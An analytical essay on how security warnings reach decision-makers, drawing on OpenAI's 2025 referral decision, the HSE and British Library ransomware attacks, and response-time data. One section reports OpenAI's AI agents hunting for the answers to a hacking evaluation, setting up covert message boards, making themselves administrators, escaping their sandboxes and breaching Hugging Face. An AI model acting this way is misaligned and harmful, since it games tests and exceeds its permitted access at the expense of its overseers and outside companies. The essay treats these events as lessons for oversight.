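The senior analyst can advise the manager that the traffic looks like theft, but only the manager can stop the server. Whoever sees the danger first should have the authority to stop a system, provided that stopping it does little harm and is easy to undo. OpenAI follows this principle when it lets its small review team ban accounts. If stopping a system could do serious harm, as with a server that supports hospital equipment, someone who understands that harm should decide. The shop falls between these cases, so its owner could reasonably let the night analyst stop payments for an hour on her own and require the manager's approval for anything longer.

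The decision to restart depends on whether the cause has gone. The manager is a poor choice to judge that alone, because he will want to be selling again by breakfast. A sensible rule would let him restart the server only after the senior analyst confirms that the attacker has no way back in.

Other decisions, such as warning customers or calling the police, take effect outside the organisation. Nobody can fully undo them, and organisations tend to reserve them for senior managers and lawyers.

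### When the manager overrules the reviewer

If the manager refuses to take the server offline, the analyst should be able to get his reasons in writing and record her disagreement. The written reasons may also show whether he understood the evidence. Where a mistake could do permanent harm, the channel should give her one appeal to a named person who doesn't report to the manager. Unlimited appeals would delay the decision until it was too late to act. The channel's rules should also require the server to be offline during the appeal if the shutdown can be undone and the harm can't.

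If the appeal fails too, the analyst can still ask for conditions that would reopen the case, such as a second burst of traffic to the same address. Without such conditions, the refusal may stand long after the facts have changed. Her remaining options, such as going to a regulator, are outside the channel and usually slow.

### When the affected person objects

An automated block often locks an employee out of the system she would use to dispute it, so she needs a phone number or a form that works without a login. The help desk must check her identity, because an intruder can dispute a block too. It should then attach her objection to the original case, so that one reviewer sees the alert, the evidence and her explanation together. That reviewer should have the power to lift the block and should not be the person who imposed it.

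In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them. In the first two cases, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that the human reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision, so a help-desk worker who can only read out the software's result would not be enough.

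The right under Article 22 probably covers closing someone's only bank account, but probably not locking a work account for half an hour, because the effect isn't significant enough. If a person genuinely assessed the case before the block, the decision was not solely automated and the article doesn't apply. The article also doesn't require the company to lift the block during the review, and the regulation normally allows a month for a response.

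Appeals of this kind mostly correct decisions that were too harsh. When a company is too lenient with a dangerous user, the people in danger usually don't know there was a decision to contest.

### OpenAI's decision of June 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police, as O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister.

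About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw a sign of possible real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and the company banned the account. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the attack. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at the local secondary school, and then herself.

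OpenAI's stated threshold for a referral was "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote in a letter that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which is a narrower test because a user can be dangerous without discussing a plan with a chatbot.

The victims' families and other plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's own investigators found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended telling the police, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Thirty complaints filed in September 2026 also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but doesn't claim to know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's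 chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and told NPR that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects more broadly that the only people examining such safety systems are those who profit from them.

### The case against reporting more

OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it balances the risk of violence with users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. Some users already object to the amount of human review. In a proposed class action covered in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies read millions of conversations without consent.

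The base-rate problem applies here as well. Suppose, for illustration, that a company flags 100,000 users a year for violent conversations and that ten of them will go on to attack someone. If reviewers refer 90% of those ten and only 1% of the rest, the police receive the names of 9 future attackers and about 1,000 other people. The referrals might still be worthwhile, since a school shooting is so much worse than a needless visit, but that depends on what the police can do with a warning. Officers had already been to Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns, so they would have had good reason to take a referral seriously. However, their earlier visits had not prevented the attack.

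British Columbia, which has also sued, disputes the privacy defence. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* summarises the province's argument that OpenAI already had the user's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. This is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI could not report her, but it doesn't settle how many other users the company should report.

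### What has changed since

In a letter dated February 26, 2026, O'Leary said that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. A conversation no longer has to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental-health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In April, OpenAI added that staff use structured criteria to assess the overall risk in the most serious cases. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised that month for not alerting the police.

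By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in a California federal court over the shooting. It asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). One plaintiff had invoked California psychotherapists' duty to protect third parties, and OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also pointed out that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

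Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the conversations sealed and ordered largely unredacted complaints to go on the public record on December 8. Outsiders may then be able to judge how serious the messages looked.

Canada's proposed online safety law, Bill C-34, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for cases involving violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). A parliamentary committee was still examining the bill in early December (HeadTopics, *Minister Anandasangaree Warns of Online Radicalization of Canadian Youth*). For now, OpenAI sets its own criteria for calling the police.

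### Why nobody called the police

A faster channel would not have changed the outcome. OpenAI flagged and banned the account in June, and the attack came eight months later. Even a month of debate would have left the police seven months to act.

The criterion for referral probably mattered most. O'Leary writes that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. Hindsight may have influenced that statement, which the company made 16 days after the attack and under pressure from Canadian ministers. But the plaintiffs' account also supports this explanation. They say the investigators found a credible threat, while OpenAI's rule required one that was credible and imminent. The leaders could therefore have been right that the case failed the written test even if the investigators were right about the danger.

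If the test ruled out every referral where the threat was not imminent, it was a bad test. Imminence indicates how quickly someone must act, but a threat that is months away can still be worth reporting, and it gives the police more time to look into it. The best argument for the requirement is that distant threats more often come to nothing, so dropping it would lead to many more needless visits. That is a reason to give imminence some weight, but not to make it a condition of every referral.

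Who had the authority to decide also mattered, whether or not Lehane took part. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that its reviewers can refer dangerous cases to the police, yet in this case employees who wanted a referral had to urge their leaders to make one. "Imminent" is vague enough that whoever makes the final decision also decides what the word means. If the employees who favoured a referral had held that authority, they might well have called the police under the old criterion. The 2026 changes leave this largely unchanged. The outside experts help with the assessment, but O'Leary's letter doesn't specify who makes the final decision or what an employee can do if a leader rejects a referral.

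OpenAI may also have missed a second chance to report the account to the police. O'Leary's letter says the work with experts on the criteria took place "several months" earlier, so the company may have loosened them before the attack. If it did, reviewing the accounts it had banned for violence under the old criteria could have led it to report this one in time. An organisation that lowers a threshold should review the cases that narrowly missed the old one.

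## Warnings that stop before reaching a decision-maker

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the warning reached OpenAI's leaders, who decided against calling the police. A year later, warnings about the company's own AI agents did not reach its leaders. In May, June and early July 2026, staff saw signs that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Between July 11 and July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

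The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and went looking for the answers. They worked in sandboxes without direct internet access and fetched software packages from an internal server. Most of what outsiders know about the warnings comes from OpenAI's August technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, also investigated, but OpenAI describes their work as an assessment of the models' behaviour.

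### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

| Date (2026) | What staff saw | Who knew | Who could have stopped the work | What the leaders of incident response lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI does not say | The existence of the board |
| June 27 | Agents searching the internal network | On-call responders | OpenAI does not say, but on-call staff advised that a stop was unnecessary | The responders' discovery of the board |
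| July 5 | A failed package server with unauthorised administrators | Incident responders | Responders, who took the server offline | The significance of the agents' messages |
| July 7 | No new alert, and the evaluations resumed | Responders knew of the break-in to the server | Whoever approved the restart, whom OpenAI does not name | What staff had found in May and June |
| July 19 | Unusual use of the server's credentials | Incident responders | Responders, who stopped the runs | The link to Hugging Face, until July 20 |

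The message board began on May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. Others found it and left their own notes, and by May 26 agents had reached the internet. The team that noticed this had the essential facts six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team told nobody or told people who saw no danger in it. It says only that in early July the board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

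On June 27, responders followed up an alert about a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections on a network. They traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. They evidently missed that agents had made themselves administrators of the server the evening before, since OpenAI reports finding this only on July 5. But they already knew that the agents were using the server in unintended ways. They also had a reassuring explanation for the alert, since a test of hacking skills is bound to produce traffic that looks like hacking.

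The agents then used the server so heavily that it failed late on July 4. The next day responders discovered the unauthorised administrators, took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. The responders also blocked the routes they had found and rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board. The repair was quick and competent, but the leaders still did not know about the board, which on-call responders had found eight days earlier. Either nobody had reported the finding to them or nobody had linked it to the new case.

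Evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again a few minutes after midnight UTC on July 8 and had a new message board by that afternoon. OpenAI's next recorded alert came on July 19, six days after the intrusion ended.

By then a warning had also come from outside. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. On July 20, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI made the connection public on July 21.

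### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI posted the same day, says that these signals "should have" and names weaknesses in escalation as a contributing cause.

The main remedy is software that reads the agents' written reasoning and their actions for signs of cheating, sabotage or attempts to evade security. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after the software raises a concern. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. The people paged have a separate 30-minute limit to establish that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

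If this second limit had covered the July 19 alert, responders would have had to rule it out or pause the runs by about 12:33. They began stopping the runs five hours later. During those five hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

The rule also reverses the burden of proof. The June run continued because nobody thought it had to stop, whereas a run should now stop unless someone can show that the alert is false. But the June alert was correct that an agent had swept the network. The responders found a familiar source for the activity, much as analysts do with the benign triggers described earlier. If staff may count "it's only our own evaluation" as a false positive, the new rule would permit the same decision.

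OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but it comes from a test on an incident whose details the company already knew. A page would also have achieved little by itself, since the June alert reached on-call staff two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it.

By August 26, OpenAI had set up its monitors to send pages automatically. It also required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools in training or evaluations. Other remedies were unfinished, including some that the technical report lists under "Changes made". OpenAI was still working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, and on a tool to halt every evaluation of a given type. The halting tool would have helped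 in July, when the company needed until July 23 to shut down all work involving the family of models behind the intrusion, and then found another version to shut down on July 29.

OpenAI also promised rules, still to come, on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems, tell affected outsiders and approve a restart. Those rules would fill most of the gaps in the table's fourth column. Until they exist, a responder who receives a page can end an experiment, but it is less clear who can prevent it from being restarted.

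### Ireland's health service, 2021

On May 14, 2021, criminals encrypted much of the computer network of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services. Many staff went back to pen and paper, and recovery took more than four months. The HSE's board commissioned an independent review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which traces the warnings from the eight weeks before the attack.

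The attacker got in on March 18, when an employee opened a malicious Excel file. On March 31, antivirus software on that computer detected two tools that ransomware gangs commonly use. The software was set to record threats without blocking them, and nobody investigated. On May 7, the software detected one of the tools, Cobalt Strike, on six servers. The HSE noticed only when an outside security supplier emailed its security operations team on May 12 and asked for a full scan of two servers.

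The team ran the scans that day. On May 13, the supplier wrote again to report threats on at least 16 systems that nobody had dealt with since May 7. The team asked colleagues to restart the servers. A restart does not reliably remove an intruder, and on the first infected computer the attacker had long since installed software designed to survive restarts. The HSE also didn't use its contract for emergency help with serious incidents.

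Two hospitals on the same network also saw signs of the attack. One, which PwC calls Hospital C, asked its own supplier on May 10 whether Cobalt Strike alerts were a concern. The supplier said the risk was low because antivirus software had dealt with the threat, but the software had failed to quarantine the files. Hospital A hired investigators on May 12, reset 4,500 passwords and asked the HSE about two suspicious network addresses. The HSE found that both belonged to its own servers but wrongly concluded that the attack was coming from the hospital.

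The Department of Health received a warning from its supplier on May 13. It called the National Cyber Security Centre and an incident-response firm, which installed detection software on most of its systems. When the attacker launched the ransomware, the software blocked it across the vast majority of the department.

PwC attributes the HSE's weak response to a lack of expertise and of procedures for handling such incidents. No senior executive or manager was responsible for cybersecurity as a whole, and the HSE had around 15 full-time cybersecurity posts for an organisation of more than 130,000 staff. But it could act quickly once someone declared an emergency. It invoked its critical incident process at 4:41 a.m. on May 14, and on a call at 5:10 its network and infrastructure specialists decided to cut all the network's connections. The chief executive told the board about 50 minutes later.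 The security team could therefore easily have reached people able to disconnect the network, but in the preceding week no one had declared an incident that would have brought them together.

A slower warning did reach the board in November 2020, when a presentation described known security weaknesses and the growing threat from ransomware. It didn't make clear that the two together could bring down the whole service, and the official risk rating stayed at 16. A warning that reaches the right people can still fail if it leaves out the consequence they would have to act on.

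### The British Library, 2023

The British Library lost most of its online systems to ransomware on October 28, 2023. Its report, *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack* (2024), is an internal review informed by outside specialists. The Library calls it "our own account" on the accompanying web page, *Learning lessons from the cyber attack*, so it deserves a little more caution than PwC's.

In this case, the early warning was passed on quite well. An intruder was on the network by 11:29 p.m. on October 25, and monitoring software blocked the suspicious activity at 12:21 a.m. The IT security manager received an alert at 1:15 a.m., extended the block, scanned for vulnerabilities, watched the activity logs and saw nothing further. At 7 a.m. the case was escalated to the infrastructure team, which analysed the logs in detail and found nothing obviously malicious. The team reset the account's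 password and unblocked the account later that day.

At 1:30 a.m. on October 28, about 49 hours after the automatic block, 440 gigabytes of data left the British Library's network. Nobody recognised a major incident until 7:35, when a member of the technology team couldn't log in. The Library and its advisers now believe the first intrusion was reconnaissance for the attack.

The two teams did investigate, but they mistakenly treated an absence of evidence as reassurance. A vulnerability scan looks for weaknesses in software, so a clean result is only weak evidence that no intruder has logged in with a stolen password. The Library's fourth lesson is that an organisation should commission an in-depth security review after "even the smallest signs of network intrusion". A SOC with 25,000 alerts a day couldn't follow that rule if every alert counted as a sign. It is more practical to require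 the review whenever someone appears to have got into the network and moved around, and to keep the account blocked until the review is finished.

A better response to the alert might not have been enough. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) that the attack escalated because an administrator account lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The Library is less certain how the attackers got in, but considers the lack of multi-factor authentication a likely contributor. Its staff had raised this risk in 2020, three years before the attack, and, in the Library's words, "perhaps under-appraised" the consequences.

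### Why the warnings stopped

In all three organisations, staff mostly judged each signal separately. Suppose one suspicious event in 1,000 belongs to an attack, and a certain kind of signal is ten times as likely during an attack as otherwise. The odds of an attack after several independent signals are

odds afterwards = odds before × 10 × 10 × ...

A single signal raises the probability from 0.1% to about 1%. Under the earlier cost rule, with an error 50 times as costly as a review, a review is justified only at 2% or above, so a reviewer would be right to close the case. Three such signals together raise the probability to about 50%. If three analysts each see only one of them, they could all follow the rule correctly and miss an attack that any of them would have escalated if they had seen all three.

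The calculation gives too high a figure if the signals share a harmless cause. Three alerts from one misconfigured server are little more evidence than one. But the HSE heard within two days from a supplier and a hospital that had each noticed the trouble independently. A practical safeguard is to display, with every new case, earlier cases that involve the same machine, account or evaluation, much as Kersten and colleagues' support tool prompted interns to look up related alerts.

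Someone also has to be responsible for resolving the question that the signals raise. At OpenAI, the security responders were responsible for a failed server, but an agent's odd behaviour could equally concern the researchers training the model. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident. An organisation can't foresee every category, but it can name a person who receives any case that doesn't fit an existing one and stays responsible for it until somebody else accepts it.

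A successful repair can also end an investigation too early. OpenAI's responders fixed a broken server, the HSE's team asked for restarts of infected servers, and the Library changed the password on a suspicious account. In each case the visible fault went away but its cause remained. At OpenAI, part of the cause was in the models. Some of the agents that set up the second message board had been in training while the first one existed, and rebuilding a server could not undo what they had learned. A case should stay open after the repair until someone has written down why the fault occurred and what evidence shows that the cause has gone. If nobody knows, someone should at least tell the person deciding on a restart.

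### Judging past decisions fairly

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Readers now know that the June 27 alert preceded a break-in at another company. The on-call staff didn't know that, and they may have seen dozens of similar alerts from hacking tests that came to nothing. OpenAI's report doesn't include a count of such alerts. The published cases are also a skewed sample, because organisations rarely publish a review when a warning never reached a decision-maker and the activity turned out to be harmless. Lone signals, missing owners and hasty repairs may be just as common in cases where nothing went wrong.

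It is fairer to judge these decisions only by what people knew at the time and the downsides of each choice. On June 27, responders knew that agents were communicating through a server meant for software packages and using it to move around the network. Pausing the run would have delayed a test, and OpenAI could have restarted it afterwards. Even a small chance of serious harm justified that delay, so the advice to continue looks wrong even without any knowledge of Hugging Face. The restart on July 7 is harder to defend, because by then responders also knew that agents had taken control of the server. The Library's decision is easier to excuse because the software had blocked the activity and two teams had looked for more and found none, although they unblocked the account without knowing who had used it.

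The best way to avoid hindsight bias is to find someone who faced similar evidence at the time. In the HSE's case, Hospital A and the Department of Health both called in investigators before the ransomware ran. Their suppliers may have given them clearer warnings than the HSE received, so the comparison isn't exact, but it does show that the danger was recognisable that week.

Where no such comparison exists, an organisation can create one by restoring the case file to how it stood on the day and mixing it with files from similar cases that proved harmless. Experienced reviewers who don't know the outcomes then decide which cases to escalate. If most of them also close the original case, blaming the person who first closed it is pointless, and the escalation threshold or the information in the file needs to change. If they escalate every case, they have probably guessed the purpose of the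 exercise.

### Drills for the escalation channel

An organisation can also test the channel before anything goes wrong by running escalation drills. These test the stage between detection and crisis, when one person has noticed something and another has to be persuaded to act. The HSE had no documented response plan for cyberattacks and had never rehearsed the technical response, and PwC recommended a programme of scenario-based exercises. The British Library advises practising regularly for a total loss of systems. Both recommendations mainly address a crisis that everyone has already recognised, while OpenAI is adding automated probes to check that its detection controls work.

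In the simplest drill, an organiser gives a junior analyst a realistic but harmless warning at an awkward time, such as 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The organiser then records when someone with the authority to stop the affected system learns of the warning, which of its facts reach that person, and when that person decides. The drill succeeds only if that person makes an informed decision in time. An acknowledged page is not enough, nor is a meeting where everyone agrees that the matter is serious. On a test system, the person should also carry out the stop.

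The three incidents suggest harder versions:

- The organiser gives one half of the evidence to a research team and the other half to the security team a month later, to see whether anyone puts them together.
- The warning comes with a plausible innocent explanation, for example that a scheduled test is running.
- The visible fault disappears as soon as someone restarts a server. The organiser then checks whether the case stays open and who approves the return to normal service.
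- Email and office phones don't work. The HSE lost both on the morning of the attack, and the Library's crisis team had to meet by WhatsApp.

Staff who expect a drill behave better than usual, so at least some drills should be unannounced. But people who have sat through many drills may then mistake a real attack for another one. The usual solution is to tell a few organisers in advance and have everyone else treat the warning as genuine until an organiser calls it off. The organisers also need a way to stop a drill from shutting down something that customers or patients depend on.

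Drills are better at finding faults than proving there are none. If a channel loses one warning in five, twelve monthly drills have a 93% chance of exposing at least one loss (1 − 0.8 to the power of 12). But twelve successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level used earlier for audits. The organiser should therefore record where each warning slowed down or lost a fact, even in drills that succeeded. For example, if the analyst reached the manager only because she happened to have his private number, the organiser should record that the channel failed.

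## How soon the answer must come

A drill can show whether a decision came in time only if the organisation has set a time limit. That limit should depend on the harm, rather than being a round number chosen for convenience, such as thirty minutes or four hours. The answer has to arrive within the reversibility window, the time during which someone can still undo the harm from a wrong decision. If backups go back 30 days, a wrongly deleted file has a window of 30 days. Nobody can recall stolen data once the thief has a copy, so a decision about a suspected theft has to come before the copying starts.

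*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) builds this idea into a framework for AI agents. The name stands for state (what the agent can observe), action space (what it can do), reward (what it tries to maximise) and constraints (the limits that hold regardless of the reward). A hard constraint blocks an action, a soft constraint attaches a penalty to it, and an escalation constraint passes the decision to a person. Every escalation constraint must declare a reversibility window, which Besanson defines as the time within which the action "can be undone without compounding cost". If nobody can answer within the window, the software must refuse the action.

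In Besanson's worked example, a purchasing agent proposes an order of €50,000 or more. The software holds the order and asks a purchasing manager, who has 600 seconds to approve, refuse or change it. A changed order goes through the checks again. If the manager doesn't answer in time, the software refuses the order. If answers regularly take longer than 600 seconds, the organisation can add reviewers, escalate earlier or block such orders.

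The 600-second limit is a parameter that the organisation chooses with its lawyers and the business owner. Besanson doesn't derive it from any harm. While the software holds the order, there is nothing to undo and waiting only delays the purchase, so the limit should be set at the point where delay starts to do harm, for example when the supplier's offer expires. With an intruder's open session, the damage can grow during the wait. The same organisation could reasonably allow a day for a held order and a few minutes for a suspicious session.

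### How fast intruders move

In a suspected break-in, the time available for an answer depends on how quickly the intruder moves. Security companies often measure breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and the move to another machine. Before breakout, responders can contain the attack by isolating one machine, but afterwards they have to find out which others the intruder has reached.

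The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. Feminella and Keyes (2026) report in *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* an average of 34 minutes and a minimum of four minutes for incidents that the security company ReliaQuest investigated. They also found that 47% of incidents began with high-privilege access, which lets an intruder skip gaining more permissions. An administrator's account should therefore have a shorter time limit than an ordinary one.

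Some intruders do serious harm without reaching a second machine. In one case from 2025, CrowdStrike saw data theft begin within four minutes of first access. In a separate August report, CrowdStrike (2026) describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The group targets online business applications, where a stolen account may give immediate access to the data.

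Other reports give longer times. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) puts the time from first access to data theft at 72 minutes in "the fastest cases". According to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), this means the fastest quarter of intrusions, so most intruders took longer. The equivalent figure a year earlier was 285 minutes. Sophos (2026) found that attackers needed 3.4 hours to reach Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls accounts and permissions across a network. However, 84% of Sophos's cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, so the figure may not apply to a large bank.

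The shortest typical time, a median of 22 seconds, measures how long the group that broke in took to hand its access to a second group. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports it for investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In 2022, the median was more than eight hours. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, which makes the handover almost automatic, but the second group may still wait before it does anything. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that such handovers appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations.

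All these companies rely on their own cases and sell services that promise a faster response. ReliaQuest's marketing calls for caution. Its *Threat Actors Achieve Lateral Movement in as Little as 4 Minutes* (2026) contrasts four minutes for automated containment with manual containment that takes "up to 16 hours" in one paragraph and 16 hours "on average" in another. The companies' percentages aren't comparable either. Both averages fell from about 48 minutes the year before, but CrowdStrike's 65% is an increase in speed, while ReliaQuest's 29% is a reduction in time. CrowdStrike's reduction in time would be 40%.

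The averages also leave out a lot. CrowdStrike's covers criminals but not government spies. An intruder whom defenders stop on the first machine has no breakout time, so the average probably misses many slow intruders and makes intruders seem faster than they typically are. But a few very slow cases can raise an average, so more than half of the intruders who broke out may have taken less than 29 minutes. Investigators also need logs to date the first access. Sophos found that cases with logs missing because of short retention had doubled in a year, partly because some firewalls keep logs for only seven days by default.

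Thirty minutes is a defensible planning figure for an ordinary criminal break-in, as long as nobody mistakes it for a worst case.

### A thirty-minute budget

The table divides a thirty-minute window, starting at the intruder's first access, among the steps of an escalation. The times are illustrative.

| Step | Minutes | Time elapsed without waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects the activity | 3 | 3 |
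| Software sorts the alert and adds background | 1 | 4 |
| First reviewer investigates | 6 | 10 |
| First reviewer hands the case over | 2 | 12 |
| Senior analyst investigates and decides | 15 | 27 |
| Software or staff contain the attack | 1 | 28 |

Two minutes remain for all waiting, both for the first reviewer to open the alert and for the senior analyst to become free. In the earlier example of a night-time page, the software waited five minutes before calling a deputy, so a single missed page would exceed the allowance by three minutes. A later section calculates how often the waits exceed two minutes, which depends on how busy the reviewers are.

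The budget also sets the senior analyst's response-time limit. The first reviewer escalates at minute 10 and containment takes the last minute, so the answer must arrive by minute 29, within 19 minutes of escalation. The company in the opening login example allowed 30 minutes. With the same earlier steps, its automatic lock would take effect at minute 41, which is 11 minutes after the window closed.

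One way to save time is to page the senior analyst at minute 4, as soon as the software has sorted the alert. Both analysts then work on the case at the same time, so the steps take 20 minutes in total and leave ten for waiting. But this has the same drawback as a direct line to the manager: the senior analyst also receives the cases that the first reviewer would have settled, so only the most serious alerts should take this route.

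People cannot respond in time to the fastest attacks, however they are organized. Detection and sorting alone use up a four-minute breakout, and a 27-second one is over before the software detects it. The outcome then depends on what the system does on its own while it waits for an answer. More automation could shorten the other steps, but in a vendor survey covered in ITPro's *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution*, 68% of threat detections still needed a person to resolve them.

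Three minutes for detection is optimistic. Kutscher gives a median dwell time (the time an intruder spends in a network before detection) of 14 days across Mandiant's investigations. For espionage, and for North Korean IT workers who had got themselves hired, it was 122 days. In such cases the first thirty minutes have long passed when the alert arrives, so the organisation should base the deadline for an answer on when the next preventable harm could occur. When the HSE's supplier wrote on May 13, 2021, the intruder had been inside for eight weeks but had not yet encrypted anything. Responders rarely know how soon the next harm will come, and after a late detection they should assume it is close.

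The time limit also has to apply outside business hours. Sophos found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware during those hours, so a limit that counts only office hours would fail in most of these attacks. The attackers' preference is weaker than it sounds, since a 40-hour working week leaves 76% of all hours outside it.

### Why an average is not enough

Besanson's comparison of the average wait with the reversibility window is too lenient. If senior analysts answer nine escalated cases after 5 minutes each and a tenth after 95, the average is 14 minutes. That is within the limit of 19, even though the intruder in the tenth case had 95 minutes before an analyst answered.

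A percentile limit would reveal late answers. With a limit on the 95th percentile, the organisation would require 95% of cases to get an answer within 19 minutes. The right percentile depends on how much harm a late answer does. With 200 escalations a month, a 95% target allows ten late answers and a 99% target allows two. With only 20 a month, one or two cases determine the figure, so listing every late answer with its cause is more informative.

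Percentiles for separate steps don't add up to a percentile for the whole process. If each of the six steps in the table finishes within its own time in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all six do so in 74% of cases (0.95 to the power of 6). A quick step can make up for a slow one, so the share of cases that finish on time may be higher. To measure that share, the organisation has to time cases from beginning to end.

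### When the clock starts and stops

The reversibility window starts at the intruder's first access, but investigators usually learn that time afterwards, if at all. For daily use, the clock can start at the logged event that triggered the alert. It should not start when an analyst opens the case, because that would leave out the wait before then. The clock should stop when someone has confirmed that the containment worked.

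Organisations need to time the senior analyst's 19 minutes separately, from when the first reviewer sends the case until a decision reaches the person who will carry it out. An acknowledgement doesn't stop the clock. Organisations with several time limits also need to check how the limits combine. For example, OpenAI's two 30-minute limits for alerts about its agents can run one after the other and take an hour.

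Even when the rules are clear, staff can improve the figures without answering any faster. This needn't be dishonest, since each of the steps below can be legitimate.

| What staff do | Why the figures improve | Rule that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Close a case just before the limit and open a new one | The clock restarts | The new case keeps the old start time |
| Lower the severity of a case | A longer limit applies | The shortest limit that ever applied still counts |
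| Mark a case as waiting for information | The clock pauses | Managers also see the total time, pauses included |
| Leave difficult cases open | Only closed cases have a final time | An open case counts as late once it passes the limit |
| Treat one attack as ten cases | Nine quick closures outweigh one slow answer | Linked cases count once, from the earliest alert |

If closures cluster in the last minute or two before the limit, reviewers who are short of time may be dismissing real attacks to meet the target. When that happens, a strict limit does more harm than no limit, so the auditors who re-examine closed cases should take extra samples from that cluster.

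Some organisations don't measure their response times reliably. Security Management's *You’re Sure Your SOC Can Detect Coordinated Threats. Can You Prove It?* (2026) covers a survey by the vendor HiveWatch of 300 people responsible for physical security, such as building alarms. Only 19% always met their own time limits, although 93% were confident of detecting a coordinated threat. Many programmes had no accurate way to track whether they met the limits. Regional centres were about half as likely as centralised ones to always meet them, and HiveWatch's chief executive suspects that each region interprets the limits differently. Security operations centres for computer networks may do better, but the same confusion could easily arise wherever several teams share a limit.

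### Legal deadlines

The EU's NIS2 directive allows far more time. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. Under Article 23, an organisation that becomes aware of a significant incident must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a notification with an initial assessment within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation or considerable damage to others.

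Two other EU laws use the same time limits. The Cyber Resilience Act sets reporting deadlines of 24 and 72 hours for manufacturers that learn of severe security incidents or actively exploited flaws in their digital products. These duties apply from September 11, 2026. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

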